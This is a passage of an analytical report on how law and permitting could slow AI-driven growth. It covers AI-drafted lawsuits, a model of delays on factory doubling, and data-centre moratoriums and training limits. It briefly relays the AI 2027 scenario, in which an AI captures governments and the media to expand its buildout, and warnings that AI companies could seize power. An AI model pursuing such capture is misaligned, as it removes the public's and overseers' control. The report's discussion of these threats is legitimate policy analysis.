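Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that such suits made up about 11% of federal civil cases for two decades and 16.8% in 2025. They cannot prove that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to chatbots at once, leaving no comparison group. But the pattern fits AI drafting well, since the rise is largest in cases that mostly require a clear account of the facts, such as consumer credit disputes, and almost absent in patent and securities cases.

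They also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-written text in 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark they cite for the detector did not include legal text, and that such tools often wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before AI chatbots, which answers part of the criticism, and the filing counts do not depend on the detector.

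Other courts report similar trends. Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 cases involving people without lawyers in its latest financial year, up from 477, but its figures do not link the rise to AI (EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026)).

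Few of these suits concern factories or power lines, so they affect builders mainly by taking up judges' time. Shah and Levy found that suits without lawyers now produce 158% more docket entries per court, such as motions and orders, in their first 180 days than they did before AI. NEPA suits will partly escape this congestion because BAAJA sends them straight to appeals courts, but a case like the one over xAI's turbines still starts in a district court.

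So far, AI has not made these suits more successful. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that courts dismissed 61.1% of complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others, even though those that looked AI-written cited more law. Some AI-assisted filings, including lawyers' filings, contain false citations. A law professor quoted in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) said there were at least 1,000 recorded incidents of lawyers citing invented sources in federal courts.

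More capable AI should cite fewer nonexistent cases, which would reduce one cause of wasted time. But a sound complaint takes longer to handle than a hopeless one, which a judge can dismiss quickly. If AI lets a group of neighbours write a brief as good as a law firm's, builders will face fewer absurd suits but more that need a full response.

### A 24-month approval, with and without AI

The numbers below are invented. In this example, the six parts run one after another, and political refusal is measured as the average time lost to votes and renegotiation.

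| Part of the delay (months) | No AI | Builder and agency use AI | Opponents use it too | Software also makes routine decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing documents | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agency reading | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed waiting periods | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Queues for officials and judges | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Field surveys | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Political refusal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 15 | 19 | 12 |

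AI shortens the approval by nine months when only the builder and the agency use it. If opponents' extra filings double the queue, the saving falls to five months, and there would be no saving if the queue reached 13 months. Even if AI removed all the paperwork and queues, the approval would still take nine months.

The time saved would be smaller if parts of the work overlapped. If biologists did the four months of surveys during the seven months of drafting, cutting the drafting to one month would save only three months, because the surveys would still take four.

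A queue can double more easily than one might expect. In the standard textbook model, with one official and cases arriving at random, the average time to a decision is

months = 1 / (cases the official can decide per month − cases arriving per month)

If an official can decide 10 cases a month and receives 9.75, a case takes four months on average. If arrivals rise by 1.3%, to 9.875, the average is eight months. Above 10 a month, the backlog grows without limit. Cohen-Sasson found that the total number of federal civil suits rose by only 2.9% after ChatGPT's release, because suits with lawyers fell slightly. In this example, even that increase would exceed the official's capacity. Real offices can work faster, hire staff or reject weak cases, so the example exaggerates the effect. Federal courts have less room to hire, because only Congress can create more judgeships.

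### When the decision is the bottleneck

Once AI makes legal drafting easy for everyone, a project can move only as fast as the people who must decide on it. In Minnesota, Donald Sauve sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge in a handwritten complaint, which the court dismissed within a month. He then submitted a typed complaint, written with ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 extra filings. Court staff had to read and catalogue each of them before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling and ordered the court to shred anything else Sauve sent (The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*). A court can do that to one person with a hopeless case, but it could not treat a well-argued challenge to a power plant the same way.

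Faster decisions would take more than better software. The US Constitution gives federal judicial power to judges, so AI can summarise a case or draft an opinion, but a judge has to rule. Rezoning land usually takes a vote of elected officials. Agencies have more freedom to automate decisions, especially where the law sets a fixed standard rather than requiring judgement. For example, software could check in seconds whether a site plan meets the half-acre limit in many of the Army Corps' nationwide permits. Congress and the agencies could speed up approvals by writing more such rules, though opponents would then fight over the rules themselves, and a standard that fits most sites will be wrong for some.

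Officials and objectors are likely to use AI against each other. Land Journal says the Financial Times presented the English trial of Google's tool partly as a counter to the flood of AI-written objections, and adds that nobody yet knows what will happen when both sides use AI. If the two sides' tools improve equally, officials could be reading AI summaries of AI-written objections to AI-written applications, and they would still be legally responsible for the decision.

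### Officials who rely on AI

In the United States, an agency must explain its decisions, and a court generally judges them on the reasons the agency gave at the time. An official who adopts an AI's conclusion without understanding it may have no adequate reasons to put on the record. Saren argues that AI-written impact statements would have to take the same "hard look" at environmental effects that NEPA requires of any others, and that those without a traceable rationale would be especially vulnerable to legal challenge.

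Saren also thinks AI-written studies could face closer scrutiny because in 2024 the Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. But that ruling was about what laws mean, and in *Seven County* the Court told judges to defer to agencies on the content of NEPA studies. Courts are therefore more likely to object to made-up evidence than to AI drafting.

Made-up evidence has already delayed government action. In September 2026 a judge halted new federal rules that cut tens of millions of dollars from local teen-pregnancy prevention grants, finding that the health department had relied on nonexistent studies that AI had apparently invented (Vohnoutka 2026, *Community Health Grants Spared For Now After Judge Finds HHS Used*). An official report on Americans' health had already cited papers that did not exist in May 2025 (Tuquero 2025, *How fake citations appeared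 in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*). South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publishing it, for the same reason (Rest of World). Former US officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that courts may overturn more agency actions taken with AI's help.

Environmental professionals disagree about which uses of AI are appropriate. A 2026 conference presentation for the National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) lists drafting full NEPA sections as a frivolous use, although PNNL and OpenAI are testing exactly that. It advises reviewers not to use any output that they cannot explain, verify and defend in a public record. Following that advice takes time, which limits how much time AI can save an agency.

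The time saved may still be worth the legal risk. Suppose AI drafting saves six months, and a court ruling that finds a serious error delays the project by 19 months. Using AI would then save time on average unless it raised the chance of such a ruling by more than about 32 percentage points. Under BAAJA, careless AI drafting is less risky for agencies in NEPA studies than in decisions under other laws, where a builder could still lose its permit over an invented source.

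## How do forecasts of an industrial explosion treat law, and how much could delay matter?

Forecasters of very fast industrial growth usually write only a sentence or a paragraph about law. Most expect it to slow the buildout without stopping it, because countries and companies would compete to remove or escape the rules. A simple model of delay supports this view as long as factories take about a year to double their own number. If that time fell to a month, legal delay would matter far more.

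Most of the forecasts below concern physical output. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) instead ask whether AI could make the whole world economy grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries.

| Forecast | Projected growth | Assumption about law |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Robots double in about a year at first, later in days or weeks | May slow the first stage |
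| Binder | Output doubles about every year, or in under two years with construction time | Slows deployment, but building moves to places that allow it |
| Denain and Rivière | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is plausible if demand surges at the end of 2027 | Already part of each country's usual building times |
| *AI 2027* | A million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Special zones waive the rules |
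| Erdil and Besiroglu | Above 30% a year, with roughly even odds this century | Rules on AI are unlikely to prevent it |

### How fast could factories copy themselves?

In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the buildings and machines used in American manufacturing are worth about twice what it produces each year, so factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double. Running them day and night under AI direction could cut that to a year or less. They describe the note as rough, and its appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years".

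Davidson and Hadshar treat construction time as a small correction, because companies can build very ambitious factories in under a year "when people are really trying". This holds only if the companies also have permission to start. They add that doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks. At that speed, even the Interior Department's 14-day environmental assessment would take up much of the construction schedule.

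Binder starts from input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other. Military planners used such tables after the Second World War to study how fast industry could mobilise again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's longer analysis, calculates the fastest growth possible if robots and AI did all the work, then adds obstacles one at a time. The figures below assume every plant runs around the clock, as in a wartime emergency. A growth rate of 0.69 means output doubles every year.

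| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers replace all workers | 0.79 | 11 |
| Mines and fossil fuels also need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 |
| Equipment also waits one month and buildings six | 0.59 | 14 |
| People also consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 |

Consumption slows this economy much more than construction does. But the waits in the third row cover transport, installation and building work, with no separate allowance for permits. A builder spends money gradually, so the average dollar is spent about halfway through construction, and a six-month wait corresponds to a building that takes about a year.

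The tables date from 2017, when American firms were already buying legally required pollution filters and safety guards, so the calculation includes some of the cost of complying with the law. It captures little of the time those firms spent waiting for permission to build.

A second table in the same analysis better shows how legal waits might affect growth. With no wait for equipment, raising the wait for buildings from six months to two years cuts the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.49, so output doubles every 17 months instead of every 12. The extra 18 months is towards the upper end of the range for legal delay estimated earlier, yet growth would still be very fast. This is the best support for Binder's view that output could double roughly yearly under heavy regulation. Permit waits might slow growth even less than the table implies, since most of the money for a building is unspent until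 work begins.

Legal delay could slow the buildout most through electricity. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to shift towards making machines. Electricity generation would need about four years to double and two more to double again, which makes it one of the slower parts of the buildout. It also depends on grid connections and power lines, where legal delays are among the longest. A year's delay there could hold back every factory that needs the power, whereas a zoning delay at one factory would affect only that factory.

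### Why forecasters expect the rules to give way

Binder accepts that regulation will "undoubtedly slow deployment" but thinks nearly every country would have to take part to stop it, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable. If the United States refused the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both refused, they would still have to keep robots and AI systems out of every other country.

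Some rules require a human worker but don't ban machines. Binder's argument about tasks robots cannot do applies to these rules too. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. The argument is weaker for licensed trades such as electrical work.

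Erdil and Besiroglu consider rules on AI itself. Governments could restrict large training runs, forbid unsupervised AI in hospitals and courtrooms, or use copyright law to keep data from developers. They concede that such rules might work for a while, because training an advanced model takes a very large data centre, which is hard to hide. A frightening accident could also build support for strict rules.

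But Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules could last for decades. They cite estimates that the computing power needed to train an equally good model halves every 9 to 16 months. After five years, the same model would need between about a hundredth and a thirteenth of the original computing power, so regulators would have to watch many more computers. Governments that kept the rules would also give up enormous wealth and possibly a military advantage. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has not stopped weapons from spreading, more than the regulation of nuclear energy.

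Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is England, which from the 1780s tried to keep its industrial lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation may delay AI's economic effects but is "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

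That conclusion applies only partly to the law that governs factories. A steelworks can't cross a border in secret as a blueprint or an AI model can, because it stands on a fixed site, with neighbours and a power line. Nuclear energy may be a better comparison for an industrial buildout, since reactors are also large, fixed and easy to oppose. Binder's argument holds up better for factories, because it requires only that some country allow them.

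If so, the speed of a country's legal system could help determine where the growth happens. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage, and whether one could lose the race to build advanced AI and still come to dominate industry. China's lead in building power lines and factories makes this plausible.

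### Special zones and twenty factories

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China both create special economic zones in 2028 to speed up a military build-up, with AI as the central planner. A zone economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and trade with the ordinary economy makes it grow faster. Some of the old rules survive outside the zones. New medicines arrive every week, but the US drug regulator still approves them at an "excruciatingly slow" pace.

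In the scenario, governments at first remove the rules because they fear a rival. By 2030 the zones are full, and an AI that has captured governments and the media easily gets permission to expand beyond them. The full-speed buildout therefore never faces an independent court or a hostile town council.

Congress could probably create such zones quickly if it wanted to, since BAAJA became law about two months after its introduction, but the zones would have to waive far more law than BAAJA did. The White House in the scenario also plans to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from weaker AI companies and give them to the leading one, raising that company's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. This is harder to accept, because the Act no longer lets a president requisition property. A real government would probably have to order the weaker companies to sell their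 computing time, or ask Congress for a new power.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible only after three years of rapid expansion, though they assume that people are in charge. The legal burden could be small. They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, so a government could speed up 20 sets of permits without changing the law for everyone. Converting American car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months each, would need even fewer permits.

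Some machines barely need large sites. Denain and Rivière report that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, production of small attack drones grew from artisan workshops to more than two million a year. Humanoid robots are harder to make because they depend on scarce precision gears.

### The view that institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. The article announces a research organisation, STABL, to study these limits.

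Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable system and its effects on society. Many AI company leaders believe in the potential and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Others want to protect existing institutions and use the obstacles to limit AI. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and say that too few people do.

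Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask how to make trials faster, whereas people who want to preserve the status quo often end the discussion at the delay. The same reasoning applies to a factory permit. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to reform the institutions that cause today's waiting times, and they do not predict that those waiting times will last.

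Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being superintelligent. They argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind invention.

Binder responds to arguments of this kind by saying that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers, who can fit into existing jobs, than like cars or trains.

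The two sides are hard to compare directly, because Kapoor and colleagues give no growth rate and write about society as a whole, while Binder counts physical goods. They differ most on whether new production has to depend on existing organisations. A new company could start with AI managers and robots and have no staff to retrain, which would avoid much of the organisational delay. It would still need land, permits and a grid connection, so law may remain an obstacle after competition has removed many of the others.

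### A simple model of delay

The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *K*(*t*) be an economy's capacity at time *t*, meaning its factories, robots and power plants. Each unit of capacity starts new capacity at rate *a*, and everything it starts opens *L* years later:

*K*′(*t*) = *a* × *K*(*t* − *L*)

The left side is the speed at which new capacity opens today. It depends on how much capacity existed *L* years ago, when the work started. If the economy grows steadily at rate *r*, then *K*(*t*) is proportional to e^(*rt*), and substituting that into the equation gives

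*r* = *a* × e^(−*rL*)

Since *r* appears on both sides, a computer has to solve this in most cases. Rewriting it in doubling times makes it easier to check. If capacity would double in *D*₀ years with no delay, and actually doubles in *D* years, then

*D* = *D*₀ × 2^(*L*/*D*)

Suppose that capacity would double every year with no delay, and that the delay *L* is two years. Capacity then doubles every two years, because 1 × 2^(2/2) = 2. The factories opening today were begun two years ago, when the economy was half its current size, so it grows half as fast as it would without the delay.

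| Delay before new capacity opens | Technology that would double capacity in a year | Technology that would double it in a month | Technology that would double it in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1 month | 1 week |
| 6 months | 15.7 months | 3.4 months | 1.9 months |
| 1 year | 18.7 months | 5.1 months | 3.2 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| 3 years | 28.7 months | 10.6 months | 7.2 months |

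If technology could double capacity in a year, a one-year delay raises the doubling time to about 1.6 years and a three-year delay raises it to 2.4 years. If technology could double capacity in a month, a three-year delay raises the doubling time to 10.6 months. The same delay lengthens the doubling time by a larger factor when technology is faster, because the economy could have grown more in that period.

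Better technology also helps less when the delay stays fixed. With a three-year delay, technology that lets factories reproduce monthly instead of yearly, 12 times as fast, speeds up growth by a factor of only 2.7. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right that institutions set the pace, even if capacity doubled in less than a year.

If the whole economy followed the model, growth would also stay above 30% a year, Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth. An economy that would otherwise double every year would still grow by about 34% a year with a three-year delay. Growth would fall to 30% only if every project were delayed by about 3.7 years. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar result with a different model, in which investments take a few years to produce returns and growth falls only slightly.

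*L* consists of construction time and legal delay. If building takes a year and law adds six months to two years, the rough range estimated earlier, then with yearly technology the doubling time rises from 18.7 months to between 21.5 and 28.7 months, or by about 15% to 50%. After five years of steady growth, capacity would be about nine times its starting level without the legal delay and about four times with the longest delay. With monthly technology, it would be roughly 3,500 times its starting level without the delay and 50 times with the longest one.

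Forethought estimates that the number of robots would have to double one to five times for their growth rate to double. If each doubling of the growth rate took three doublings of the number of robots, going from yearly to monthly doubling would take about 11 doublings, or a 2,000-fold increase in robots. That would take five or six years even with no delays, so the legal system would have some time to adjust before delay did the most damage.

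### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that builders apply for permits only when they are ready to build, but in reality they can apply early. If capacity can double every year and a permit takes two years, a builder that applies to build four times as much as it could build today would never have to stop. That is ambitious but possible. If capacity can double every month, it could double 24 times during the wait, so the builder would have to apply to build about 17 million times as much. No official could judge such an application, so applying early helps most when growth is slow.

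One approval can also cover many plants, as the EU's proposed baseline permits for data centre zones would. Suppose that an approval takes three years and lets a site expand 16-fold, and that the builder applies for the next one on the day it starts using the first. If the technology allows capacity to double every year, the site takes four years to fill, so the next approval arrives in time and law causes no delay. If capacity can double every month, the site is full after four months and the builder waits almost three years for more space. Capacity then doubles every nine months on average, only slightly faster than the 10.6 months in the table.

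The model also holds *L* constant, but governments can shorten it when they feel enough urgency, as the US Army did at Hanford and Germany did for its gas terminals. Cutting *L* from three years to six months would shorten the doubling time from 28.7 months to 15.7 with yearly technology, and from 10.6 months to 3.4 with monthly technology. Faster growth would therefore give governments a stronger reason to shorten it. But faster growth could also frighten voters, and public alarm can lengthen the wait, as the moratoriums on data centres show. Queues at the agencies would grow too as applications multiplied.

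The most serious omission is that officials can refuse projects as well as delay them. In the model, capacity keeps doubling however long the delay, but a fixed limit on new plants each year makes each doubling take twice as long as the last. If an economy had 100 plants and officials approved 50 more each year, it would take two years to reach 200 plants, four more to reach 400 and another eight to reach 800, even if each plant could be built in a day.

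Binder's central argument is that a cap in one country might not limit the world's capacity. Suppose most countries froze their capacity while the rest, with a tenth of the world's total, kept doubling theirs every year. The countries still building would match the original world total in about 3.3 years, or 3.3 months if their capacity doubled monthly. With faster doubling, the same permit delay therefore holds back more growth, but the countries still building also make up for a partial freeze sooner.

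The countries that kept building would need their own supplies of chips, machine tools and precision gears, and today a few industrial economies make most of these. If those economies all imposed caps and stopped exporting the equipment, the others might start from a thousandth of world capacity. If their capacity doubled every year, they would need about ten years to catch up.

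## Is legal friction a useful brake on AI?

Some people who fear advanced AI welcome legal delays because a slower buildout leaves more time to make the technology safe. Legal friction slows the construction of factories and power plants, but it would do much less to slow an intelligence explosion, which could run largely on chips that companies have already installed.

### The case for friction

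The main argument for legal friction is that it could give developers time to test their systems and legislators time to write rules. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a national moratorium on data centres "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to his Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause helps only if officials spend it gathering data and working with companies and residents. New York, the first state to impose a pause, stopped issuing environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Its environment department must propose new policies in the meantime on issues such as power and pollution, but nobody has to test an AI model before the pause ends.

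Zoning and pollution laws are also already in force and give residents a say, while federal limits on powerful AI models are still proposals. In *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, Ruddock (2025) recounts how city officials in The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use secret. Ruddock, who works for the campaign group Free Press, thinks even a brief local moratorium helps a community facing some of the richest companies in history.

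Large sites are also hard to hide. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards, so a government has its best chance to intervene before training ends. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, which puts most of them within reach of American law.

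### The bills for a national moratorium

In December 2025, more than 200 groups called for a national moratorium on data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Ocasio-Cortez's House office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

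The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt the construction and upgrading of any data centre that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very power-hungry server racks. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that:

- require the federal government to approve AI products as safe before their release;
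- share the economic gains with workers and prevent job losses;
- stop new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or taking subsidies, and let affected communities refuse them.

Those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. If Congress could not agree on them, the moratorium would continue indefinitely. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute prefers a time-limited moratorium.

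Sanders put AI risk at the front of the bill. Its findings cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". They also cite the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as supporters of a slowdown. But both supported one only if other countries slowed down too, and the bill would halt building only in the United States.

Neither bill had moved beyond committee by August (LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, a group of current and incoming House members urged passage (Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026)). Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, but he would end it once Congress guaranteed that electricity rates would not rise (VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*, reprinting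 the Washington Examiner).

Party leaders are more cautious. Frank Pallone, who is in line to chair the House energy committee, wants to try federal standards first and keep a moratorium as a threat (Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said in July that his party had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" The current bills expire with this Congress in January 2027. An analyst quoted in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) expects a similar proposal in the next Congress but doubts it will get much support. Trump would almost certainly veto a moratorium, so the chance of a national one before January 2029 is probably below 5%.

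### Permits slow buildings, not software

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a data-centre ban that covers only the United States. Both are leaders of ControlAI, a group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI. They expect companies that cannot build to spend the money on better algorithms instead. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model like GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, has fallen from about $43,000 to $73. Better chips account for some of that fall, so it overstates the gain from better algorithms.

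Barnett reports estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. That range allows a rough calculation. Suppose a company's chips would normally double each year, and a freeze holds them constant for one year while its software keeps improving. If chips multiply by *c* a year and software efficiency by *e*, then

delay = length of freeze × ln *c* / (ln *c* + ln *e*)

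| Yearly gain from better software | Delay caused by a one-year freeze |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 4.6 months |
| 10-fold | 2.8 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 months |

This agrees with a guess in **Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI**, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that a full year's freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only "a matter of months". The first row is closer to the case of a steelworks, which better software helps much less. Legal friction therefore delays an industrial explosion more than an intelligence explosion.

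The best reply is that AI research also needs chips, for experiments and to run many AI researchers at once. If so, a freeze would slow software progress too, and the delays would be longer than those in the table. Sanders's bill would also go further than ordinary permits, because its ban on upgrades would stop companies from putting new chips into old buildings.

### Would the work move abroad?

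Leahy and Alfour call a ban in one country "unilateral disarmament". American companies could build in the United Arab Emirates instead, and Chinese companies would keep building. The new host might not regulate AI developers any more strictly than the United States does.

Sanders's answer is to ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. No country appears to meet all the bill's conditions, so the ban would at first cover allies such as Britain and Japan. It would slow foreign buildouts but also encourage China to make more of its own chips and sell them to the countries that had lost American supplies.

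The Gulf is also less attractive than it was. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* argues that Gulf governments may still regulate lightly but "can no longer claim geopolitical stability". This makes a large, quick move abroad less likely, but it does little to weaken the objection about China, which already has its own data centres and approves power lines much faster.

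### Ability that builds up during a delay

Researchers call unused potential an overhang. If algorithms improve while construction is frozen, companies will be able to train much stronger models as soon as new chips come online, leaving safety testers little time to study each step. A commenter on the LessWrong essay fears that new computing power would then "rapidly" produce dangerous systems that nobody knows how to handle.

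Overhang is a stronger objection to a national moratorium than to everyday legal friction. A moratorium would end everywhere on one day, and companies could have power plants and stored chips ready for it. Agencies grant ordinary permits site by site, so capacity grows gradually. Chips also lose value quickly, which discourages companies from storing them for years.

### Hospitals, clean power and defences

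Environmental review depends on a project's effects on land, air and water, whatever its purpose. A solar farm can wait as long for approval as a gas plant, and solar developers have often faced lawsuits. A factory making vaccines or air filters to protect people from an engineered disease would need building and pollution permits like any other factory.

A moratorium on data centres alone avoids most of this, though Sanders's definition would still cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer that hospitals used for drug research. Friction also doesn't affect some parts of the AI industry. Factories that make servers and electrical gear for data centres face "virtually no opposition", according to a Wired reporter quoted in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

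Another objection comes from the left. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth. This could happen if companies with data centres already running faced fewer new competitors and could charge more for computing power.

### Would friction survive when it mattered?

A brake on AI matters most when AI abilities are rising fast and governments fear that a rival will get ahead, but governments also set aside permit requirements under those conditions. The United States did so for land in 1942, and Germany for gas terminals in 2022.

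Congress weakened the rules this year without an emergency, passing BAAJA within weeks of the local votes against data centres. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, described the law as a major boost for the AI boom.

BAAJA requires new AI data centres to cover the electricity costs they add (Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026)). If the rule works, it will remove Hawley's stated reason for a moratorium, and perhaps much of the public's. Opposition based on electricity bills can end even if no one has made AI safer.

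One advantage of legal friction is that it is harder to remove under pressure, because it comes from thousands of separate towns, states and courts. A president could suspend a single federal limit on AI in a day if the law allowed it, but BAAJA left local zoning in place. It is still unsettled whether an order under the Defense Production Act could override towns and states.

### The power to suspend the law

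BAAJA changed the rules for every developer, but an official chooses who gets an emergency exemption. If capacity doubled every year, a company that got a two-year head start would have four times its rivals' capacity. The official could favour a political ally, and whichever company was chosen would owe its lead to the official.

Leahy and Alfour warn that powerful AI could let the companies that make it seize power from the American government. They quote an AI company's chief executive, who calls AI companies "the next tier of risk". Emergency exemptions could make a takeover easier by giving one company most of the computing power, or by letting a president build robot factories and weapons without the consent of Congress or the states.

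Some emergency powers, such as the American power to requisition property and most of Germany's special procedures for gas terminals, lapsed because the laws behind them had expiry dates. But the national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025, because each president had renewed it. Wartime leaders also depended on millions of workers and soldiers, who expected a return to normal life. A government whose factories and weapons ran on AI would need fewer people's cooperation, so fewer people could press it to give the powers back.

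The AI Now Institute proposes a clause that would forbid federal agencies from overriding state, tribal or local reviews. The clause would protect these governments' separate vetoes but also keep every delay they cause. Heavy friction is also dangerous because the more ordinary law slows builders, the more valuable an exemption becomes. Faster approvals under rules that apply to everyone, subject to court review, would probably reduce the temptation to suspend the law.

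### Friction against deliberate limits

Barnett describes a limit on training, based on an agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. People could keep using existing AI systems, and countries would inspect one another. A licensing system could similarly require a developer to have approval and a safety case before a large run.

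*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a more flexible tool, a monthly ceiling on estimated risk. An AI company could go at full speed until it reached the ceiling, then slow down just enough to stay under it and move the freed computing power to safety research.

| Tool | Does it hit the dangerous activity? | Can officials adjust it? | Would it last under pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
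| Ordinary permits and lawsuits | Barely, since they apply to buildings of every kind | Not in response to AI risk | Partly, because many bodies hold vetoes |
| National data-centre moratorium | Partly, since it limits chips but not software | Poorly, because it is either on or off | Doubtful |
| Training limits or licences | Yes, while dangerous models need large training runs | Yes, by changing the threshold | Probably only if rivals accept inspection |
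| Risk ceiling | Yes, if someone can measure the risk | Yes, month by month | Doubtful, if companies measure their own risk |

Training limits also become less effective as software improves. To block the same abilities after two years, a threshold would have to fall 9-fold at Barnett's slowest rate of software progress and 3,600-fold at the fastest. Barnett therefore thinks that governments would also have to restrict some research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) discusses a worldwide pause in making AI chips, since the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could monitor them far more easily than thousands of building sites.

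The deliberate tools do better on the first two tests, but no government has fully adopted any of them. Legal friction might help such a tool last once adopted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause advanced AI. As each adds computing power during the pause, a country that cheats can pass the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one example, cooperation holds for 18.9 months. Slower construction in both countries would lengthen that period, but US permit delays would not slow construction in China.
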